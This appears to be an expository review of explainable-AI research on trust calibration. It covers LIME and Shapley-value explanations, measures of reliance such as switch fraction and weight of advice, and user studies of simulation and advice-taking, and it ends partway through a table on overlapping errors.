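# Trust calibration in explainable AI, from classifiers to generative systems

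## Classifiers, explanations and the measurement of trust

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that looks for ways to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. One of its main aims is trust calibration, which means that people trust a model about as much as it deserves and, ideally, can tell which outputs to use and which to ignore. Between about 2016 and 2023, researchers ran many user studies on whether explanations help with this. Most used classifiers, models that assign each input one label from a short fixed list. Many people now use AI mainly through generative systems, which produce text, code and images, and it is unclear how far the older findings and methods apply to them. Those methods depend on easily overlooked features of classifiers.

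### A classifier, its boundary and its confidence

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used a task typical of this literature. Participants read a short profile of a person from 1994 census data and predicted whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each profile listed the person's age, sex, race, marital status, years of education, type of employer, occupation and weekly hours. A classifier made the same prediction after being trained on about 34,000 other census records labeled with the true answer.

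An invented classifier with only two attributes is enough to show the mechanics. Suppose it computes the probability *p* that a person's income exceeds 50,000 dollars like this:

$$p = 0.05 \times \text{years of education} + 0.01 \times \text{weekly hours} - 0.5$$

The label is "above" if *p* is above 0.5 and "below" otherwise. A woman with 16 years of education who works 50 hours a week gets a *p* of 0.8 and the label "above". A man with 10 years of education who works 40 hours a week gets 0.4 and the label "below". On a graph of education against hours, the points where *p* is exactly 0.5 form a straight line called the decision boundary. Someone with 12 years of education and a 40-hour week is on that line, so one extra hour of work changes the label to "above". Real classifiers often have curved boundaries in hundreds of dimensions, which nobody can draw, but like this toy classifier,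 they always give the same profile the same label.

The confidence score is the model's probability for the label it outputs, here 80% for the woman and 60% for the man. A score is informative only if it matches how often the model is right, so that about eight in ten predictions with a score of 80% are correct. Engineers also call this calibration, though it is a property of the model and unrelated to anyone's trust. Zhang and colleagues checked that their classifier was calibrated in this sense before they showed participants any scores.

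A classifier's confidence drops near its decision boundary, but errors can occur anywhere. If the census records had contained hardly any farmers, a classifier could be confidently wrong about farmers far from that boundary. A model's error boundary separates the inputs on which it tends to be right from those on which it tends to be wrong, and this is the boundary a user needs to know. Zhang and colleagues treat a correct mental picture of it as key to working successfully with a model.

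### Two ways of explaining one prediction

A local explanation describes why a model gave one particular output. The classifier studies focus mostly on one kind, feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input pushed the output up or down. The formula is enough to explain the two-attribute classifier but not a neural network with millions of parameters, so researchers build a simpler stand-in for the network.

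Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method, LIME. It hides random parts of the input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, with more weight on the copies that stay closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation:

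$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is the input and *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models. 𝓛 measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the altered copies of *x*, π weights each copy by its closeness to *x*, and Ω penalises complexity, such as using more than a set number of words. The resulting explanation holds only near *x*. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

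Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its members. An attribute's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that attribute joins the ones already known, over all the orders in which the attributes could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

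*F* is the full set of attributes, *S* runs over the subsets that leave out attribute *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the attributes in *S* are known. If education and hours vary independently in the toy classifier, with averages of 12 years and 40 hours a week, the starting value is 0.5. The woman's four extra years of education add 0.20 and her ten extra hours add 0.10, bringing the total to her 0.8. The order in which attributes are added makes no difference here because the classifier's formula is linear. It would matter in a model where long hours raise the output only for graduates, which is why the contributions are averaged over all orders.

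Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, a missing attribute must score zero, and an attribute's score must not fall when its effect grows. LIME's explanations have the same additive form, but its usual weights were chosen by judgement, and the resulting scores can break these conditions. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values exactly.

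Neither formula includes the true answer, so both methods explain the output whether it is right or wrong. The case for using them to calibrate trust is therefore indirect. One hope is that people know enough about the subject to spot a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and have no connection to either subject. Zhang and colleagues describe another hope, that no attribute will stand out in an uncertain case and that seeing this will make people more cautious. This seems less reliable, because two large contributions that cancel out leave the score near 50%, just as eight small ones do.

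### How a generative system produces its output

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose someone asks why the woman in the example probably earns more than 50,000 dollars. After the opening word "Her", the next word might be "education" with probability 0.5, "hours" with 0.3 and "job" with 0.2. Each draw changes the probabilities for the next word, so a different early word can lead to a different argument. With three plausible words at each of twenty steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sentences. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At the lowest temperature, the system always picks the most likely token and the text largely stops varying, but it is still only one of the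 many texts the model could have produced. Many image generators produce varied pictures because they start from random noise and refine it step by step.

A classifier reports the most likely label, and the probability of that label estimates the chance that it is correct. A language model's token probabilities instead estimate how the text will continue, and a false sentence can be a very likely continuation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can also be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes it hard to score with measures that mark every answer right or wrong.

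### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary of the user studies predates explainable AI and comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (overreliance on automation) from disuse (neglect or underuse of it, commonly as a result of false alarms). They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a job without regard for what happens to the people doing it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of misuse and disuse. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

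Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that may follow, and it also depends on the person's intentions and circumstances. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice from someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option available. Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and people often trust systems that lack it.

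A questionnaire measures trust as an attitude, but reliance has to be measured from behaviour. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) used both methods, asking people how much they trusted a model and counting how often they revised their predictions to match it. The two measures are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with the tendency to follow AI advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to score lower on the questionnaire. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". That person sounds like a careful user, but a study that measured success by high questionnaire scores would have counted them as a failure.

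### Calibration overall and case by case

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See also distinguish resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole.

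The refinements are needed because a user can know a classifier's overall accuracy without knowing which of its answers to trust. Suppose a classifier is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a user who knows this follows it in 80 cases picked at random. On average, the user will follow 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A second user follows it in exactly the 80 cases where it is right. Both users have a fair idea of the classifier's overall reliability, but only the second has calibrated trust case by case, which local explanations are supposed to make possible.

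People cannot always judge case by case when to follow a model, even in principle. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If a model's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow the model if it is better than the person on average, and never to follow it if it is worse. Case-by-case judgement helps only when at least some errors are systematic. When explanations fail to help in an experiment, the explanations may therefore have been poor, or the model's errors may have been ones that no explanation could have exposed.

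Researchers have often confused raising trust with calibrating it. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) describe a widespread assumption that explanations increase trust, and object that an explanation can just as well reveal a reason for distrust. They find this ambiguity in the LIME paper, which exposes a bad model in its newsgroup example but presents explanation as a way of "getting humans to trust" machine learning.

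Raising trust can help when the model is much more accurate than the person. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on detecting deceptive reviews in which the model was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Explanations and accuracy figures led participants to accept more of the model's predictions, both correct and incorrect, and their scores improved. Anything that made people accept more predictions would have raised their scores, so the gain is not evidence that they had learned to tell good predictions from bad ones.

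### The standard measures on one table

Most experiments on reliance use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from research on human advice. A participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers need the first answer to know what the participant would have done alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found this sequence in 20 of them.

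The table below lists ten invented cases from the income task. Each estimate is the percentage chance that the income exceeds 50,000 dollars, and an estimate over 50 counts as the answer "above". The last three columns give one person's final estimates in three imagined versions of the experiment: with the classifier's answer alone, with an explanation that is merely persuasive, and with an explanation that helps the person see where the classifier is right.

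| Case | True income | Person's first estimate | Classifier's estimate | Final, no explanation | Final, persuasive explanation | Final, informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above | 70 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | below | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | below | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | below | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | above | 30 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | above | 20 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
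| 7 | below | 70 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 8 | above | 80 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 9 | below | 30 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 10 | below | 20 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the classifier's. Without an explanation, the two match in cases 1 to 5, so the rate is 5 out of 10. In four of those five cases, the person agreed with the classifier from the start and had nothing to decide.

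The switch fraction leaves those cases out. Zhang and colleagues compute it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer, and regard it as the stricter measure. Cases 5 to 10 are disagreements and the person switches only in case 5, so the fraction is 1 out of 6. Raees and Papangelis define it more loosely, as how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. If the denominator is all ten cases, the same behaviour gives 1 out of 10, so switch fractions from different papers are comparable only when the denominators match.

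Weight of advice is for numerical answers and can register a partial move:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. In case 5, the person moves from 30 to 70 when the advice is 80, which gives 40/50, or 0.8. The mean over the ten cases is 0.38. A value below 0.5 is consistent with *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), which found that respondents tended to give their own opinion more weight than another person's.

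Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that, unlike these three measures, take account of whether the person or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person ended up right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the correct answer. In the table, cases 5 to 7 count towards relative AI reliance and cases 8 to 10 towards relative self-reliance.

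| Measure | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 5/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Switch fraction | 1/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Mean weight of advice | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relative AI reliance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Relative self-reliance | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Correct final answers | 7/10 | 5/10 | 9/10 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement from 5 to 7 out of 10, and both extra agreements are mistakes. Relative self-reliance falls from 3 out of 3 to 1 out of 3, relative AI reliance does not change, and the person gets fewer answers right than the 6 they would have got alone. The informative explanation produces the same agreement rate, switch fraction and mean weight of advice, so a researcher with only those three measures could not tell the two explanations apart, even though the person gets 9 answers right with the informative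 one.

In case 4, the person and the classifier are both wrong, and so is the final answer. An older scheme, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts this as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it, along with every other case of initial agreement, on the grounds that nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the advice or on themselves. Not labelling it overreliance seems right, but the advice has moved the person's estimate from 60 to 70, making them surer of a mistake, and the two ratios can't measure that change.

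Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a classifier and, for half of them, LIME highlighting of the influential words. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people had not simply become more compliant. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so self-reliance could still have dropped by several points. Average trust on the questionnaire hardly differed, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the difference in AI reliance.

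The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The intervals were wide, from about 1% to 25% for the loss of self-reliance. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model errs and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Decision-theoretic measures are meant to include both factors, which the ratios leave out.

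A single score for appropriate reliance hides the trade-off between following right advice and overriding wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations' effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. A general rise in compliance will lift a combined score whenever most of the advice is right, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better discrimination between right and wrong advice.

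Another practical weakness of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance is that they rest on few cases. Each participant in the hotel-review experiment judged 16 reviews, and the classifier's advice was wrong on half of them. People alone were right about 55% of the time, so each ratio would have drawn on roughly four reviews per person. To get that many, Schemmer and colleagues had to choose the reviews so that a classifier with 86% accuracy was right only half the time. Zhang and colleagues also oversampled uncertain cases, which lowered their classifier's accuracy from 84% to 75%. People who see that many errors may well become warier of the model than they would in ordinary use.

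## Whether people can predict what a classifier will do

A person can accept or reject a classifier's advice without understanding the classifier, so researchers have tested understanding more directly by asking people how the classifier works or having them predict its output.

### A classifier that looked for snow

The LIME paper contains the best-known early study of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labeled new photos "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

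The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction, and answered the same questions again.

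Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, and hearing the same questions again may have prompted some students to reconsider. The flaw was also very easy to find. It had a single cause that was visible in the photos, nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing the explanations, and they knew from their training that classifiers pick up accidental patterns.

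Explanations also helped people without such training. The newsgroup classifier that scored 94% on held-out posts got only 57.3% right on pages from religious and atheist websites. A second version, trained after researchers removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). Here too, the bad reasons were easy to recognize, and crowd workers who compared explanations from the two versions were good at picking the one that worked better on the websites. Anyone going by held-out accuracy would have picked the other.

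Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on data altered so that a false signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) indicated one of the labels. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it assign that label to more than 85% of them. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers had told only some of the participants about possible false signals.

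Without explanations, the median rating of the flawed classifiers was 4, with or without the warning. Among people who had no warning, it was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, which is the middle of the scale and not a clear rejection. The median fell to 2 only when people had both the warning and an explanation based on concept activation, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. To use it, someone must already suspect the tag or the stripes. Feature attributions also often highlighted the false signal in sound classifiers that did not use it. The snow study therefore seems to be a good guide only to flaws that people can see and half expect.

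### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Asking people to name a flaw works only if the researchers already know the flaw. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two more general tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what change to the input would produce a different output.

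With the two-attribute income classifier, a forward question might be which label the classifier gives a man with 14 years of education and a 35-hour week. The answer is "above", because *p* is 0.55. A counterfactual question might be how to change the label of the woman with 16 years of education and a 50-hour week. Cutting her week to 20 hours would change it. Her Shapley values, 0.20 for education and 0.10 for hours, show that education contributed more, but not how far her hours would have to fall.

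### Five methods under stricter controls

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the most careful of the early simulation tests. They used two neural network classifiers. One labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with about 81% accuracy, and the other performed the census income task, with about 83%. In their version of the counterfactual task, participants saw an edited copy of the input and predicted the classifier's output for it, rather than having to invent a change themselves.

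The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five words or attributes with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the classifier would very probably give the same answer.
- The prototype method showed the stored training example most similar to the input, along with the features that made them similar. It is a classifier in its own right, which labels each input by its nearest stored example, so it can't be added to an existing model.
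- The decision boundary method showed a path from the input to a similar one with the opposite label. It sampled variations of the input, kept those that crossed the boundary, and chose the one with the fewest edits. It then made the edits one at a time, always taking the one that least changed the gap between the scores for the two labels, and displayed the gap at each step.
- A composite combined the other four, with only the last step of the boundary path.

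In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. The result for each explanation method was the change in participants' accuracy between rounds.

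Hase and Bansal list four controls that no earlier test had combined. The first was that they never explained the input whose output people had to predict. LIME displays the classifier's predicted probability, so a participant who saw a LIME explanation of a test item could read off the answer. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation of the original input but not of the edited version whose output they had to predict.

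The second control was the round without explanations. People learn a good deal from plain examples, and average accuracy in that round was already 62.7% for reviews and 70.7% for census records. Researchers who measured only the round with explanations might have credited the explanations with all of this accuracy.

Third, the classifier was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half, so a participant who ignored it and always gave the true answer would predict only 50% of its outputs. Without this balance, the same strategy would have predicted about 83% of the census outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the same balance in tests where language models stand in for the human participants.

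Finally, participants had to answer every item. If they could have skipped some, a method like Anchor could have scored well with a very reliable rule that covers only a few inputs.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They had to pass a test on how their explanations worked. Ten came back for a second method and dataset, and the 32 participants gave 2,166 responses in total. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns pool the forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two pool the two datasets.

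| Method | Census records | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 | +0.99 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +5.01 | +1.71 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +1.68 | +3.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | +5.27 | −1.93 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +0.33 | +3.80 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's gain on census records (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's gain on counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Both gains are uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly 2 to 20 points and 1 to 18 points. If no method had any effect, 20 comparisons at the 5% level would still produce about one significant result on average, so these two need replication. The intervals are also wide enough that some of the other methods may have helped by several points without reaching significance. The study did not control for practice,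 since no group went through both rounds without explanations. Practice probably mattered little, because four of the five forward changes are close to zero or negative.

Two of the film reviews show how an explanation can help or fail. The classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", and the edited sentence kept both words while replacing "sucks" with "bothers". Of the six responses from people using LIME or the prototype method, three were correct before the explanations and five afterwards. The classifier rated the other review positive when it described a "bittersweet film" that was "rich with human events", but negative when the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". Anchor's rule was that the review contained "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to a sentence without that word. LIME gave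 each of its five words a weight below 0.04, so people could not have guessed from the weights that the edits would change the label. After the explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

Participants also rated on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict how accurately participants anticipated the system's output. On the film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for census records was similar. The composite was among the best-rated methods on census records but raised accuracy there by only a third of a point. Researchers who only ask people whether an explanation is good can therefore easily choose one that doesn't help people predict the system.

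### Is simulation too hard a test?

Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to use it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, addressed this by giving participants one test item after every two training items. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews. Participants could also edit a review and see how the prediction changed, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

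Even so, no explanation reliably improved people's predictions. For a neural network called BERT, people were right 57.1% of the time without explanations and 56.4% with LIME, both barely better than guessing. Explanations didn't reliably help with a simple linear classifier either, where they were the actual weights of the words. This is stronger evidence against the explanations than Hase and Bansal's, since memory and lack of practice are less likely to have caused the poor results.

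The explanation methods did differ in their effects on a second task in the same study. Participants had to edit a review to make the classifier less confident in its label, without changing the experience the review described. On test items, where nobody saw explanations, people who had trained without explanations reduced BERT's confidence by 9.2 points on average, compared with 6.1 for people who had trained with LIME and 23.6 for the best group. The best group's explanations came from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, and included a list of the 20 words it associated most strongly with each label. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of a classifier's associations without knowing how it combines them. That seems right, and it means that a person who fails a simulation test may still have learned something useful.

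How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested feature attributions for image classifiers on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the benefit of any one method varied widely across the scenarios.

### Predictable models and unnoticed mistakes

People who can predict a model well might be expected to notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The task was regression, in which a model produces a number instead of a label. The model estimated New York apartment prices from either two or eight attributes. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the result, but the estimates were the same for nearly every apartment,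 so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed the model's estimate of an apartment's price, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own. Those who saw the two-attribute formula guessed the model's estimates most accurately. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw an eight-attribute model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's estimates.

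The last apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate for it was far too high because the model added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, except among people who also saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These results fit the suspected cause well and suggest that the harm depends on how the task is laid out and is fairly easy to prevent, at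 least when someone can tell in advance which cases are unusual.

Professionals can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine an income model with one of two common tools, either a software package for Shapley values or a display of a model that adds up a separate curve for each attribute. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only 4 of the 11 noticed the spike. One data scientist looked at it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

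In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant. About half saw charts with the attribute names rearranged so that the least important attributes appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it about as ready for use. Respondents with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Hase and Bansal had excluded people who did not understand their explanations, so the gains may be even smaller in ordinary use than in their study.

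### The objection to proxy tasks

People who use a classifier at work can see its output, so they don't have to predict it. Doshi-Velez and Kim classed simulation, in which people predict a model's output, as a simplified task that should "maintain the essence" of a real one, but left open which features a task needs to do that. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that simulation changes something essential because it forces people to study the explanation, which they may hardly look at when making their own decisions.

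The study used photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's answer in view, and 65 of them also saw explanations.

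| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

The proxy task showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations, but in the real task people caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals than with the ingredient lists. Most people preferred the similar meals in the proxy task, but in the real task most preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer errors with them. The main results held when Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments. They think the ingredient lists took more effort to check, so people who were free to skip the checking accepted the AI's answer.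 A smaller study supports this indirectly. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which makes it hard to ignore an explanation, 8 of them preferred the similar meals.

The objection is a convincing warning against choosing explanations by simulation scores alone, and the apartment experiments also support it. It applies less clearly to tests like Hase and Bansal's forward task. Buçinca and colleagues displayed the explanation for the same item people had to predict, so their proxy task measured how well people could read an explanation, not what they had learned about the AI from earlier ones. The similar meals may also have helped in the real task without teaching anyone about the AI. A participant who saw sweet potato fries offered as a match for churros could notice the mistake by looking at the food.

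Simulation can also be closer to a real decision than it appears. When there are only two possible labels and a person knows the true one, predicting the classifier's output is the same as predicting whether it will be wrong. A balanced test therefore measures some knowledge of when the classifier errs, provided that people can judge the true answers. The meal experiment gave a worrying result about understanding, regardless of how people would have used the AI's advice. They had the true answer in front of them, but when the AI's explanation contained a mistake, such as identifying beets as bacon, they predicted its output correctly only about 40% of the time.

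Some tasks depend on being able to predict what a model will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers who have to apply a decision rule themselves, and developers who want to know where a model will fail before anyone uses it. They used the same skill in their own study when they came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's formula and seeing that it would overprice it.

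## Whether explanations help people decide when to follow a classifier

Unlike simulation tests, advice-taking experiments study the decision people face at work, which is whether to accept a classifier's answer. These experiments compare people who see only the answer with people who also see a confidence score or an explanation.

### Confidence scores and Shapley values in the income task

Zhang and colleagues wanted people and the classifier to be about equally good at predicting income. Crowd workers know little about census data, so each profile also showed, for each attribute, how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than 50,000 dollars. The figure for executives and managers, for example, was 5. Participants still had to combine eight such figures into one prediction.

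The 72 participants practiced on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction, were shown information from the classifier, chose between the two predictions, and learned whether each was right. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. The 40 profiles came in equal numbers from five bands of classifier confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. On these profiles, the classifier was right 75% of the time and people working alone 65%.

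The researchers varied three things, which gave them eight groups of nine people. Half the participants saw the classifier's confidence score. Half saw its prediction, while the others had to choose whether to let the classifier decide without seeing its prediction. Half worked with a classifier that lacked marital status, the most informative attribute, and these participants knew that they had this information and the classifier did not.

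Without confidence scores, people switched to the classifier's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With scores, they switched more often when the classifier was more confident (p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern). Nearly all of the change came from more switching in cases above 80% confidence. Between 50% and 80% the scores made little difference, although people seemed slightly warier below 60%. The scores therefore helped people see when to trust the classifier much more than when to doubt it. The pattern also held for people who could not see the prediction. Knowing that the classifier had no data on marital status had no measurable effect, which was reasonable because leaving it out lowered the classifier's accuracy by only one point.

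Despite the better-calibrated switching, people's final answers were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart of Shapley values. The charts had no visible effect. People switched about equally often in every band, as people had with no extra information, and their final accuracy was slightly lower if anything. But each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit and is weak evidence against Shapley values. It did show that people switched more with confidence scores than with the charts (p < 0.001).

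The charts may have failed because one attribute can stand out even when the model is uncertain, a problem that would apply in larger studies too. One argument for feature attribution was that this would not happen. Zhang and colleagues give two low-confidence profiles in which marital status stood out as the main reason for predicting a high income. Marital status is a sensible reason, and it often appeared in confident predictions as well. To notice the uncertainty, people would have had to add up all the bars and see that they nearly canceled out.

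### Overlapping errors

Zhang and colleagues think the confidence scores did not raise accuracy because people and the classifier struggled with the same cases. People were less accurate than the classifier in every confidence band, so even when a low score gave them good reason to doubt it, they had no better answer of their own. In the high bands, where the scores increased trust, people already mostly agreed with the classifier.

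Suppose a person is right in 65 cases out of 100 and a classifier in 75. With only two possible labels, whenever the person and the classifier disagree, exactly one of them is right. A person who always knew when to switch to the classifier's answer would therefore be right in every case that at least one of them got right. The number of such cases depends on how much their errors overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Both right | Only the classifier right | Only the person right | Both wrong | Best possible joint score |
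|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person also makes all of the classifier's errors | 65 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
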